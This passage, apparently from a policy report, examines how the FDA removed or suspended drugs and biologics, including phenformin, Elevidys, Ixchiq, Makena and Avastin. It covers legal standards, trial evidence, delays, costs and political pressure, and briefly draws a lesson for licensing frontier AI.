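The judge asked only whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious, meaning a clear error of judgement with no rational link between the facts and the choice. He did not decide who was right about the medicine, and disagreement among respectable experts was not enough to make the decision arbitrary. On 21 October, two days before the deadline, he refused to block the order. He also refused to give the government final judgment without a trial, because the two sides still disputed material facts.

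Later evidence suggests that Califano was right about the danger. *Epidemiology of adverse drug reactions to phenformin and metformin* (Bergman, Boman and Wiholm, 1978) reviewed the side effects reported in Sweden from 1965 to 1977. Of 51 cases of lactic acidosis, 50 involved phenformin and one metformin, a closely related diabetes drug. The American order had no effect on sales elsewhere, and twenty years later *Lactic acidosis induced by phenformin is still a public health problem* (Enia, Garozzo and Zoccali, 1997) warned about the drug in Italy.

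### Why Secretaries rarely use the power

Congress added the imminent-hazard power in 1962, and Corcoran wrote that no Secretary had used it before Califano. Phenformin is probably still the only human drug a Secretary has suspended this way. The Health Research Group later asked another Secretary, Margaret Heckler, to ban two anti-inflammatory painkillers. According to the Pink Sheet's *PHENYLBUTAZONE/OXYPHENBUTAZONE LABELING REVISIONS REQUESTED BY HECKLER*, FDA advised that the drugs were not an imminent hazard, and Heckler chose to revise their labels.

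Califano's criteria help explain why the power is so seldom used. The Secretary has to predict that FDA will win the ordinary case, so most of that case must already exist. With phenformin it did, since the advisory committee had voted nine months earlier and the Bureau of Drugs had begun proceedings. The Secretary also has to rule out milder remedies, and will often find one, as Heckler did. Finding one has probably become easier since 2007, when Congress let FDA order label changes and restrict prescribing. And because the Secretary cannot delegate the decision, a cabinet member has to defend it personally against doctors and patients who want the drug.

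### The law for biological products

FDA licenses biological products, which include vaccines and gene therapies, under a different law, the Public Health Service Act. Its regulation on suspending those licences, 21 CFR 601.6, doesn't require a finding of imminent hazard. The Commissioner needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a ground for revoking the licence exists and that it creates a danger to health. One ground for revocation is that the product is not safe for all of its intended uses.

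The Commissioner has also delegated this power to the director of the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER), the counterpart of CDER for these products. That director, who was Vinay Prasad in the summer of 2025, is two levels below the Secretary and can stop sales of a vaccine in an afternoon.

### Elevidys

Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that affects boys. A single infusion delivers a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein they lack. FDA granted accelerated approval in 2023, against the advice of some of its scientists, as WBUR (2025) reported. In 2024 the agency extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

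On 18 July 2025 FDA announced that it had asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of its gene therapy Elevidys and that the company had refused. FDA cited the deaths of three patients from acute liver failure, none of whom could walk. Two were teenagers who had received Elevidys, and the third was a 51-year-old in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus to carry the gene.

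Sarepta said it had first heard of the request from the press that day, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. In a letter to patients, Sarepta (2025) pointed out that the third death involved a different disease, dose and manufacturing process, and that it had told FDA about the death on 3 July. It also said its data showed no new danger to boys who could still walk.

FDA had not used its power to suspend the licence, but Sarepta could not ignore the possibility. On the day of the request, Commissioner Marty Makary said the agency was considering whether to withdraw Elevidys entirely, BioPharma Dive reported. On 21 July, Sarepta (2025) agreed to pause all US shipments from close of business on 22 July.

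On Friday 25 July, FDA said it was investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys. On Monday it concluded that the treatment had not caused the death and recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk. BioSpace's *Prasad Out at CBER Following Sarepta Rollercoaster and Conservative Criticism* reported that the inquiry took less than one business day. Fierce Biotech's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* noted that FDA offered no conclusions about the three deaths that had prompted its request to pause shipments.

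Patients and politicians had both pushed for this. FDA said it would keep listening to the patient community, and in *Sarepta to Resume ELEVIDYS Shipments to Ambulatory Patients* (2025) the advocacy group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy thanked it for doing so. The activist Laura Loomer and the former senator Rick Santorum attacked Prasad's handling of Elevidys, and he left FDA on 29 July. Three unnamed people cited in News India Times' *What the ouster of a top FDA regulator shows* said the White House had directed his removal. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research group, told Inside Health Policy for *Prasad Leaves FDA After Sarepta Furor, Conservative Backlash* that pressure had overturned a decision he based on scientific evidence.

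I would not put the whole reversal down to pressure, however.

The deaths were all among patients who could not walk, and the pause stayed in force for them. On 18 July FDA had already told Sarepta to restrict the product to patients who could walk. In November 2025 FDA approved a label with that restriction and a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. The original request to stop every shipment therefore probably went further than the evidence justified. But FDA explained its retreat so little that outsiders could not tell whether the reasons were scientific or political.

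### Ixchiq

Prasad returned within two weeks. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 August that he was back at FDA's request to lead CBER, and on 22 August he suspended the licence for Ixchiq.

Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain that can last for weeks or longer. The vaccine contains a live, weakened form of the virus, which can cause a similar illness. FDA granted accelerated approval in November 2023 because the vaccine produced antibodies, and the confirmatory trials were unfinished in 2025.

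In May 2025, after reports of serious illness in older people, FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing use of the vaccine in people aged 60 or over. FDA also used its 2007 power to require a new label. FDA approved the label and lifted the pause on 6 August, while Prasad was away. The label advised most American travellers against the vaccine and warned of the risk to older people with chronic illnesses.

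Prasad explained in *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6* what changed in the next 16 days. On 14 August the CBER director's office asked for a new search of the government's database of suspected vaccine injuries. The search found four more serious reports, all from abroad. Three concerned people in their seventies and eighties. The fourth concerned a 55-year-old man with high blood pressure who was recovering from symptoms that suggested meningitis or encephalitis. Prasad argued that this case helped show that the reaction could affect adults of any age.

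The total was now 32 serious cases, including 21 hospitalisations and three deaths, from about 51,000 doses worldwide. Tests had found the vaccine virus in five patients, one of whom died of encephalitis, so the vaccine almost certainly caused some of the harm. But 28 of the 32 cases were known before the FDA lifted the pause. Six of those 28 were in people under 65, an age group with no reported tests for the vaccine virus.

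Prasad's other argument was a comparison of the vaccine's benefits and risks for travellers to an outbreak like the one on La Réunion in 2025. CBER staff had made this comparison in July, so FDA had it too when it lifted the pause. They expected 100,000 doses, given to people aged 12 to 64 before a six-month trip, to prevent 41 hospitalisations and cause 485 serious adverse events.

The figure of 485 is hard to reconcile with the injury reports in the same memo. Seven reports from 32,949 doses in people under 65 come to about 21 per 100,000, and at that rate the vaccine prevents more harm than it causes on a six-month trip. Such reports usually miss cases, as Prasad noted, and a twofold undercount would cancel the advantage. For trips of up to four weeks, the vaccine causes more harm than it prevents at either rate, since it prevents only 7 hospitalisations. These comparisons also assume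 that the vaccine is 97% effective, which no trial had shown. Prasad's conclusion therefore looks sound for short trips but much less certain for long ones.

CBER asked the maker, Valneva, on 21 August whether it would stop distribution voluntarily, and Valneva did not say it would. The suspension took effect by telephone at 1:35 the next afternoon. In the letter confirming the call, FDA (2025) told Valneva to stop shipping, with no wind-down period, and to notify its distributors, and warned of criminal penalties.

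Valneva (2025) called the decision sudden and said that the four cases resembled those already described on the label. The company sent FDA a formal response and was still waiting for further information about it in January 2026, when FDA also put its research application on hold over a new case abroad. Valneva then voluntarily withdrew its American licence application, almost five months after the suspension (Valneva, 2026). The delay hurt the company, although delay ordinarily helps a sponsor.

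Regulators elsewhere disagreed with each other. The European Medicines Agency had lifted its own age restriction in July 2025. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, ended the vaccine's authorisation in October 2026. The MHRA's *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* (2026) gives much the same reason as Prasad, that the benefits for travellers no longer outweighed the risks. Valneva (2026) replied that the British decision rested on known data and that the European Union, Canada and Brazil still authorised the vaccine.

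### What speed gained and cost

| | Phenformin | Ixchiq | Elevidys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Secretary's order | CBER director's order | Request to the maker |
| Evidence | Estimated 4 to 60 deaths a month | 32 serious cases, 3 deaths | 3 deaths, one on a related product |
| Users | Roughly 370,000, implied by the death estimates | About 23,000 US doses | No count in FDA's announcement |
| Alternatives | Insulin, diet | Avoiding mosquito bites, other vaccines | No similar gene therapy |
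| Notice to the maker | Three months, with a public hearing | One day | Hours |
| Time until sales stopped | 184 days from the petition | 7 days from the new reports | 4 days from the request |

Of the three removals, phenformin's is the best argument for an emergency power. The drug had by far the most users, and waiting for the ordinary case to finish would probably have led to deaths, even on the Bureau's lowest estimate. Its removal was also the slowest. The makers and doctors gave their views before Califano decided, which may be part of why his order survived in court.

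The two removals in 2025 took days, and the makers had little chance to respond first. Removing Ixchiq by mistake would not have done much harm, because few Americans used the vaccine and most travellers had little need of it. But the mistake would have been hard to correct. Valneva earned little from Ixchiq and had weak reasons to spend years fighting for it, so nobody ever tested Prasad's figures at a hearing.

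Elevidys had far more determined defenders. A pause is hard on families when the disease goes on destroying muscle, and these families had allies with access to the president. Prasad lost his job within two weeks of the request. Two weeks after his return, he suspended a travel vaccine without comparable opposition. Giving a specialist the power to suspend a product makes it quicker to use, but leaves the specialist vulnerable when the product's users are organised. A law that allowed a regulator to suspend a frontier AI licence would also have to specify who gives the order, for products with far more users than any of these.

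## Makena: thirty months from proposal to withdrawal

CDER proposed withdrawing Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, because it didn't seem to work. The drug could cause blood clots and depression, but nobody claimed that it was killing people every month, so the emergency powers didn't apply. CDER instead used the expedited procedure for accelerated approvals, and Makena stayed on sale for 913 days after the proposal. FDA had never before formally forced a drug with an accelerated approval off the market, as Perrone reported in *FDA orders immediate withdrawal of only drug approved for preterm birth prevention* (2023). In earlier cases, the makers withdrew their drugs once FDA had made its intentions clear.

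### Trial 002 and the approval in 2011

Makena's active ingredient is hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a synthetic version of progesterone, the hormone that helps the womb sustain a pregnancy. Doctors gave it weekly to women who were carrying one baby and had a history of spontaneous preterm birth (before 37 weeks). The ingredient was decades old. Bristol Myers Squibb had sold it for other conditions until the late 1990s, according to BioPharma Dive.

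The case for using the drug in pregnancy came from Trial 002, which the National Institutes of Health ran between 1999 and 2002. The trial randomly assigned 310 women to the drug and 153 to placebo. According to CDER's slides for its 2022 hearing (FDA, *Presentation by the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*), 37% of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo, a relative risk of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.84). Births before 35 and 32 weeks were also less common on the drug, though the evidence for this was weaker.

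The placebo group had done worse than expected. The trial's planners had assumed that 37% of untreated women would deliver before 37 weeks and that the drug might cut this to 25%. Instead, the treated women delivered early at the rate the planners had expected without treatment. This gave critics a reason to suspect that chance had raised the placebo group's rate, though it doesn't show that the drug did nothing, because the trial may have enrolled women at higher risk than planned.

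Trial 002 also provided little evidence about whether the drug helped babies. Preterm birth matters because it can kill or disable them, but delaying birth doesn't necessarily prevent that. CDER pointed out that labour may start early because something is wrong in the womb, and the baby may then do better outside it. In the trial, 6.2% of pregnancies treated with the drug ended in miscarriage, stillbirth or the death of the newborn, compared with 7.2% of those given placebo, and chance could easily explain the difference.

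CDER granted Makena accelerated approval on 3 February 2011, judging that fewer births before 37 weeks were reasonably likely to mean healthier babies. It usually wants two good trials but accepted one. In return, the sponsor had to complete a confirmatory trial, PROLONG, to find out whether the babies were healthier.

### PROLONG finds no effect

PROLONG ran from 2009 to 2018 and used essentially the same entry criteria as Trial 002, but it enrolled almost four times as many women, 1,708 in nine countries. Makena did not improve either of the trial's two main measures, the share of births before 35 weeks and the share of newborns who died or had a serious complication such as severe bleeding in the brain.

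| Outcome | Trial 002, Makena | Trial 002, placebo | PROLONG, Makena | PROLONG, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 310 | 153 | 1,130 | 578 |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Newborn died or had a serious complication | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

A null result like this rarely proves that a drug is useless, but it can set an upper limit on the drug's likely benefit. For births before 37 weeks, PROLONG's confidence interval ran from a 12% reduction in risk to a 28% increase, while Trial 002's ran from a 16% reduction to a 46% reduction. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Either Makena worked for the women in Trial 002 but not for those in PROLONG, or one of the trials was misleading.

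The sponsor argued that the trials' results conflicted because they had enrolled different women, while CDER argued that Trial 002 was the outlier. Both agreed that PROLONG had failed to verify a benefit to babies, which allowed but did not require FDA to withdraw the approval. They spent the next four years arguing about whether it should.

### Where the time went

| Stage | Days | Main activity |
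|---|---|---|
| PROLONG's result (8 March 2019) to CDER's notice (5 October 2020) | 577 | Publication, advisory committee, CDER's proposal |
| Notice to hearing request (14 October 2020) | 9 | Sponsor's reply |
| Request to grant of a hearing (18 August 2021) | 308 | Sponsor's data, then FDA's ruling |
| Grant to hearing (17 October 2022) | 425 | Document disputes, choice of committee, briefs |
| Hearing to decision (6 April 2023) | 171 | Presiding officer's report, final briefs, decision |

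The 913 days from proposal to withdrawal do not include the 577 days between the announcement of PROLONG's results and CDER's notice proposing withdrawal. The results came out three years after the trial was due to finish, according to *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023). AMAG, then the sponsor, announced them in March 2019, and CDER took them to an advisory committee that October. All 16 members agreed that the trial had not verified a benefit to babies, and 13 said that the two trials together did not amount to substantial evidence of effectiveness. Yet they recommended withdrawal by only 9 votes to 7. Five of the six practising obstetricians wanted to keep the drug, according to *Makena Withdrawal* (Brennan, 2019). AMAG asked CDER for a meeting to discuss further studies. CDER refused, but still took 342 days after the vote to issue its notice.

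AMAG requested a hearing within nine days of the 15 that the regulation allowed. It obtained extra time for its evidence and submitted it on 4 December 2020. FDA then took 257 days to grant the hearing. During that period, Covis Pharma, which had bought AMAG, took over the application, and Acting Commissioner Janet Woodcock recused herself because she had taken part in CDER's consideration of Makena. She delegated the case to FDA's Chief Scientist, Denise Hinton, who granted the hearing and appointed Witten to preside. It's hard to say how much of the delay the recusal caused, but FDA acts as both prosecutor and judge in these cases, and having to keep the two roles apart probably takes time.

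The longest stage was the 425 days before the hearing, most of them spent on preparation. Witten describes having to settle disputes between the two sides over document requests and other matters, write the committee's questions and set the rules for submissions. Witten also asked both sides what expertise the committee needed and asked professional societies for nominations. Nine of the 16 members were temporary appointees. The notice announcing the hearing's date was published 364 days after the hearing was granted, and the hearing lasted three days.

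Witten recommended withdrawal in a report on 19 January 2023, three months after the hearing. Both sides had until 6 March to comment on it. Robert Califf, by then the Commissioner, and Namandjé Bumpus, the new Chief Scientist, decided the case a month later. Congress had amended the procedure in December 2022, but the changes did not apply to cases already under way.

The sponsor used 60 of the 913 days to request a hearing and submit its evidence, the only steps for which the regulation set a deadline. Covis benefited from the other 853 days of delay but did not cause all of them.

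### Whether PROLONG tested the wrong women

Covis's best argument in its briefing for the hearing was that PROLONG had tested Makena in women who had much less need of it (Covis Pharma, 2022). Black women, who have a higher rate of preterm birth than white women in the United States, made up 59% of patients in Trial 002 but under 7% in PROLONG. Russia and Ukraine accounted for 61% of PROLONG's patients, and Covis suspected that doctors there had dated earlier pregnancies from the last menstrual period instead of by ultrasound. If so, some women may have entered the trial without ever having had a preterm birth. On placebo, 12% of PROLONG's patients gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 31% in Trial 002. Covis argued that this left too few early births to detect a benefit, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) agreed.

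Despite its low rates of preterm birth, PROLONG was large enough to record more preterm births than Trial 002. Its percentages imply about 390 births before 37 weeks, compared with about 200 in Trial 002, and it also had more births before 35 weeks. If Makena had cut the risk by a third in these women, as it appeared to do in Trial 002, PROLONG would very probably have found a reduction. Ellenberg, a committee member, argued at the hearing that even in a trial that is too small, a drug that works should look somewhat better than placebo, and Makena did not.

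Covis's argument therefore depended on Makena working better in high-risk women, and CDER's answer was strongest on this point. In Trial 002, the effect had been similar in Black women and other women, and similar whether a woman's previous baby was born before 34 weeks or later. PROLONG found no effect in any subgroup specified in advance. Its 391 American patients did no better on Makena either, though only 113 of them were Black, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

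Covis then proposed a narrower label for women who had previously given birth before 34 weeks. It had examined the records of more than 210,000 pregnancies and shown that one early birth strongly predicts another, but this was not evidence that Makena helps these women. For that, Covis relied on a subgroup of 87 PROLONG patients and a new measure, the time from joining the trial to giving birth, capped at 35 weeks. Covis itself called this analysis "hypothesis generating". CDER objected that Covis had chosen both the subgroup and the measure after seeing the results, and that the measure treated a stillbirth like a live birth at the same date.

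An earlier high-risk subgroup, from the December 2020 submission, had a worse flaw. According to FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), the sponsor had selected the subgroup's trial sites partly by how often their placebo patients delivered early. Choosing sites where placebo patients did badly tends to make a drug look effective even if it does nothing.

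The two sides also read the same outside evidence differently. In 2021 the EPPPIC research group pooled the results of 31 trials of progesterone-like drugs. AMAG announced that the study supported Makena in high-risk pregnancies. CDER looked at the five placebo-controlled trials of Makena's ingredient in women carrying one baby and found no reliable benefit. It also reviewed observational studies and trials in other high-risk groups, such as women with HIV or carrying twins, and none showed a statistically significant effect. These studies had weaknesses, and some covered women outside Makena's approved use. Still, if the drug worked as well as Trial 002 suggested, it's surprising that none of them detected a benefit.

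### No alternative treatment

Covis's other main argument was that women would lose Makena, the only approved drug for preventing a repeat preterm birth and the standard care for a decade. It said that withdrawal would hurt Black and poorer women most, and that many patients would turn to riskier versions made by pharmacies. It also pointed out that FDA had left Proamatine, a drug for low blood pressure, and Iressa, a cancer drug, on the market after their confirmatory trials failed. CDER replied that those cases were different, but its past leniency had given Covis precedents to cite.

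This argument depends on whether Makena works. CDER replied that any risk is too much if a drug has no demonstrated benefit, and women were having up to 20 injections per pregnancy in the hope that it would help. Covis countered that only 37 of 356,327 patients, or 0.01%, had reported blood clots, whereas 0.12% of pregnant women normally have them. This comparison isn't evidence of safety. Taken literally, it would mean that Makena prevents nine out of ten clots, but it is more likely that most clots went unreported.

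CDER's safety evidence was also limited. It cited a study that had found more cancer in people whose mothers took the same hormone during pregnancy, but CDER acknowledged that the finding was indeterminate, and its case for withdrawal did not depend on that study.

### Whether approval helps or hinders the next trial

Covis wanted to keep Makena on sale while it ran another trial, which it thought would take three to six years. It reported that 11 of the 12 investigators it surveyed at Trial 002's academic centres were interested in taking part. CDER expected the trial to take at least ten years and thought it infeasible in the United States while Makena remained approved. A woman who has already lost a baby to preterm birth has little reason to join a trial with a one-in-three chance of placebo, as in PROLONG, if her doctor can prescribe the drug. The committee's patient representative said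 "I would find a way to get it" in that position.

PROLONG is the best evidence for CDER's view, because the approval helped to weaken the trial that was supposed to test the drug. The sponsor struggled to enrol American women after the approval and recruited most of its patients in Russia and Ukraine. Covis then discounted the result because so few patients were American. It also suggested that treatment guidelines recommending the drug had kept higher-risk women out of the trial.

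CDER thought the approval would also hinder studies of more promising treatments. Observational studies could not supply the missing evidence, because doctors were advised to consider Makena for every eligible woman, and women who went without it would differ from those who took it.

One committee member, Eisenberg, disagreed and thought withdrawal would frighten patients away from a new trial. CDER's ten-year estimate is also questionable because it was based on PROLONG, which was slow partly because Makena was on sale. A trial after withdrawal might go faster. Witten agreed with CDER about recruitment but said the decision should depend mainly on benefits and risks to patients, not on what was convenient for research.

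### The votes and the public

The 2022 committee had 15 voting members and one non-voting industry representative. Ten of the 16 were practising obstetricians. They voted as follows:

- 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not verified a benefit to babies
- 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena reduces preterm birth
- 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market during another trial

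The last vote was far more lopsided than the 9 to 7 vote in 2019. The committee's membership had changed, which may explain part of the shift, but by 2022 CDER had also tested Covis's explanations in detail and found little to support them. The long preparation probably contributed to the clearer verdict.

Several members stressed that nobody had proved Makena ineffective. Ellenberg said doctors were back where they had been before anyone studied the drug, but still voted against Makena. Eisenberg abstained on the second question for much the same reason. Uncertainty counted against Makena because the question was whether the evidence showed that it worked. If CDER had needed to prove that Makena didn't work, it might well have lost.

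Medical societies were slower to stop recommending the drug. ACOG and the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine had endorsed the hormone soon after Trial 002 and held that PROLONG did not cancel the earlier result. In September 2022, professional societies were still advising doctors to use Makena or at least consider it.

Twenty members of the public spoke at the hearing. Some patients said Makena had helped them. The Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance argued that results from American women of colour should count for more than results from white women in Europe. Elise Erickson, a midwife and researcher, replied that race is not a biological category and that Black women deserved better data before anyone recommended the drug to them in particular. Others worried about exposing a fetus to synthetic hormones. Public Citizen, whose Health Research Group had petitioned against phenformin in 1977,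 called for Makena's prompt removal in *FDA Must Promptly Withdraw Approval of Medication for Prevention of Preterm Birth*. Several speakers complained that others had not disclosed their financial ties.

### The wind-down that Covis wanted

On 7 March 2023, the day after the deadline for final briefs, Covis announced that it would withdraw Makena voluntarily. Pharmaceutical Technology (2023) attributed the reversal to a harsh new report from FDA, though Covis later said it had asked for an orderly withdrawal soon after the hearing. It wanted a wind-down of at least 21 weeks, according to Pink Sheet's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. That is about as long as the longest course of treatment, from the 16th week of pregnancy to just before the 37th. Women who had just begun treatment could have finished it, and Covis could have sold its remaining stock. Daniel Aaron, a legal scholar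 at Harvard, told Craven that the proposal was probably just a way to extend sales.

CDER still wanted a formal order. It told the Pink Sheet that an order would be more certain than a promise to withdraw the drug at some future date, and would remove the generic versions at the same time. Removing the generics mattered because they made up more than half of Medicaid's claims for the drug between 2019 and 2021. Covis could stop selling Makena, but it had no control over the eight generic approvals.

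Califf and Bumpus refused the wind-down and withdrew all nine approvals with immediate effect on 6 April (Federal Register, 2023). According to BioPharma Dive, they wrote that too little evidence of effectiveness remained "to balance any level of risk". Their decision was consistent with the phenformin case, because phenformin's users had needed time to change to another treatment. Makena's users had no other treatment to change to and, on FDA's view of the evidence, would lose no benefit by stopping.

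In practice the end was less abrupt. The order made it unlawful to ship Makena between states, but FDA acknowledged that some stock had already been shipped. Califf and Bumpus left the practical details to CDER, which accepted that some doctors might keep using the stock they had. American Regent, a generic manufacturer, stopped distribution at once but told customers in its *Product Information Bulletin* (2023) that doctors' offices and pharmacies might still have a limited supply. Some women could therefore have finished their treatment after the withdrawal.

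### Versions made by pharmacies

The withdrawal also left open whether pharmacies could keep compounding the drug (making it to order for individual patients). Before 2011 they had charged about $20 an injection. Makena's maker at the time, KV Pharmaceutical, announced a price of $1,500 and cut it to $690 after protests, according to RAPS (2012), a society of regulatory professionals. In March 2011 FDA said it did not plan to act against pharmacies that continued to compound the drug.

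The quality of these versions was disputed for years. Chollet and Jozwiakowski (2012), in *Quality investigation of hydroxyprogesterone caproate active pharmaceutical ingredient and injection*, tested 30 compounded injections and found that eight failed a potency test. One of ten samples of the raw ingredient was glucose. Both researchers worked for the company that sold Makena and stood to gain from such results. RAPS reported that FDA's own analysis found no major safety problems, although the agency considered approved drugs more dependable.

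Covis used the same worry to defend the approval. Witten doubted that withdrawal would increase compounding, since demand might fall instead, and thought keeping an approval was the wrong way to deal with the risk anyway.

Three weeks after the decision, Public Citizen asked FDA to ban compounded versions, in its *Petition to Amend 21 C.F.R. § 216.24 to Include Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate Injection* (2023). In July 2024, almost 16 months after the withdrawal, FDA staff recommended a ban on compounding the hormone to prevent preterm birth, according to *FDA Briefing Document* by Buhay, Taylor and colleagues (2024). The hormone also remained approved for several conditions in women who are not pregnant, including advanced cancer of the womb.

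### What the delay cost

Makena brought in more than $1.5 billion between its approval and March 2023, according to BioCentury (2023). Brennan reported sales of $387.2 million in 2017, before the confirmatory trial failed. Sales then fell. Covis told the hearing that use had dropped by 45% since PROLONG's publication, so many doctors evidently cut back before FDA withdrew the drug.

Much of the spending on Makena was public. Medicaid, the government health insurance programme for people on low incomes, covered 42% of American births in 2019. In *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025), the Center for Evidence-based Policy at Oregon Health & Science University estimated that Medicaid spent $362.3 million on Makena and its generics from 2019 to 2021, of which $251.7 million was federal money. At least 66,260 Medicaid patients received the drug in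 those years. The brand-name version accounted for 44% of the claims but 98% of the spending.

The health department's inspector general gave a larger figure, nearly $700 million from 2018 to 2021. Axios' *Preterm birth drug saga reflects concerns with FDA's fast-track process* (2022) attributes all of it to Medicaid, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) includes Medicare, the programme mainly for older people. The extra year explains some of the gap between the inspector general's figure and the Center's, and the Center also allowed for the rebates that drug makers must pay. The Center's estimate ranged from $339 million to $820 million.

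Neither estimate covers exactly the period of the dispute. If Medicaid had spent at the average rate the Center estimated for 2019 to 2021, it would have spent about $300 million in the 30 months between CDER's notice and the withdrawal. The true figure is probably lower because use of Makena was falling.

Medicaid has to cover an approved drug if the maker has signed a rebate agreement, so Makena's approval kept public money going to Covis after PROLONG had failed. Private insurers had more freedom to limit coverage, but Pink Sheet's *Makena's Reimbursement Coverage Remained Unchanged After Confirmatory Trial Failure* reports that researchers at Tufts Medical Center found private plans still covered the drug without restrictions. The researchers suggested that FDA may have encouraged this by leaving Makena on the market.

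## Avastin and Pepaxto: two cancer drugs before and after the 2022 reform

FDA had used the expedited procedure once before Makena. In November 2011 it withdrew Avastin's accelerated approval for breast cancer, 11 months after CDER proposed doing so. Press reports that FDA had never forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market before Makena are still correct, because Avastin lost only that use and stayed on sale for other cancers.

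Congress rewrote the withdrawal procedure in December 2022. FDA first used the new version on Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, and finished in less than eight months. According to FDA Law Blog, Pepaxto's was the third accelerated approval that FDA has withdrawn, after Avastin's and Makena's. The reform may not be the only reason for the speed, because Pepaxto's sponsor had stopped selling the drug in the United States 20 months before CDER opened the case.

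### Avastin's approval for breast cancer

Avastin (bevacizumab) is an antibody that slows the growth of the blood vessels feeding a tumour. FDA approved it for bowel cancer in 2004 and later for cancers of the lung, kidney and brain. Its sponsor, Genentech, also sought approval for breast cancer that had spread, based on a trial called E2100. In the trial, 722 patients took the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, either alone or with Avastin. Adding Avastin lengthened median progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, by 5.5 months, but patients did not live measurably longer.

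Doctors judged progression mainly from scans, and they knew which patients were taking Avastin. *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) reports that a blinded review confirmed the delay in progression, but 10% of patients had incomplete data and the trial had lost track of 34%. In December 2007 FDA's advisory committee voted 5 to 4 against approval. FDA granted accelerated approval anyway in February 2008, on condition that two more trials, AVADO and RIBBON1, confirm the benefit. Both had already begun, according to *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval* (Karst, 2011).

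Genentech submitted their results in November 2009. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 means that patients on Avastin had the event at a lower rate than those on chemotherapy alone.

| Trial | Chemotherapy | Patients | Median delay in progression | Hazard ratio, progression or death | Hazard ratio, death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 722 | 5.5 months | 0.48 | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
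| AVADO | Docetaxel | 736 | 0.9 months | 0.62 | 1.00 (0.76 to 1.32) |
| RIBBON1 | Taxane or anthracycline | 622 | 1.2 months | 0.64 | 1.11 (0.86 to 1.43) |
| RIBBON1 | Capecitabine | 615 | 2.9 months | 0.69 | 0.88 (0.69 to 1.13) |

Unlike Makena's confirmatory trial, these trials found an effect that was unlikely to be due to chance, but CDER objected that it was too small. Pazdur (2010), who ran FDA's cancer drug office, wrote in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* that FDA had told Genentech the new trials would have to confirm the size of the benefit in E2100. He suspected that E2100 had overstated it. Researchers had stopped that trial after 65% of the planned events because the results looked good, and chance may inflate the results of a trial stopped at such a moment.

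How far the benefit shrank depends on the measure. The median delay in progression fell by between a half and five-sixths. The reduction in the rate of progression or death, as measured by hazard ratios, fell less, from 52% to between 31% and 38%. But slower progression was only a stand-in for living longer or feeling better, and none of the trials showed that Avastin helped patients do either. In the pooled results, 37% of patients on Avastin had severe, life-threatening or fatal side effects, compared with 23% on chemotherapy alone. Pazdur attributed the deaths of about 1% of patients to Avastin, although Vitry and colleagues report that treatment-related deaths were equally common in both groups.

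The advisory committee voted 12 to 1 in July 2010 to recommend removing the breast cancer use. CDER proposed withdrawal on 16 December.

### The hearing in June 2011

Genentech asked for a hearing within a week. It wanted to keep the approval while it ran another trial with paclitaxel, and in its final submission it offered a narrower use with extra risk controls, according to Pink Sheet's *Genentech Restricts Population In Last-Ditch Bid To Keep Avastin's Breast Cancer Claim*.

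Genentech's scientific case depended on Avastin working unusually well with paclitaxel, since the new trials had mostly paired it with other chemotherapy. Pazdur replied that neither clinical nor laboratory evidence supported this. Genentech itself had proposed AVADO and RIBBON1 as the confirmatory trials, expecting a similar effect whichever chemotherapy patients took. The European Medicines Agency nevertheless kept Avastin's approval for use with paclitaxel, reasoning that the combination delayed progression without shortening lives. The regulators disagreed mainly about how much a delay in progression was worth, rather than about the data.

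About 17,000 women with advanced breast cancer were taking Avastin when CDER made its proposal. FDA received around 450 public submissions, mostly from people who wanted to keep the approval, and 35 members of the public spoke at the hearing. Some women credited Avastin with their survival and called themselves "super-responders". They could have been right, because a drug with a modest average effect can still help a few people a lot. But they had taken Avastin with chemotherapy, so nobody could tell which drug had helped them. Pazdur accepted that such a group might exist but said no data showed who belonged to it.

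Survivors were also overrepresented at the hearing. A speaker from the support group SHARE described one member who had bled severely and another woman who had suffered a brain haemorrhage, and said such people "don't come to testify". The National Breast Cancer Coalition supported withdrawal. Vitry and colleagues found that most patient groups opposed it, but Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, said the major breast cancer organisations were in favour. These accounts may differ partly because the witnesses included groups for ovarian, colon and kidney cancer.

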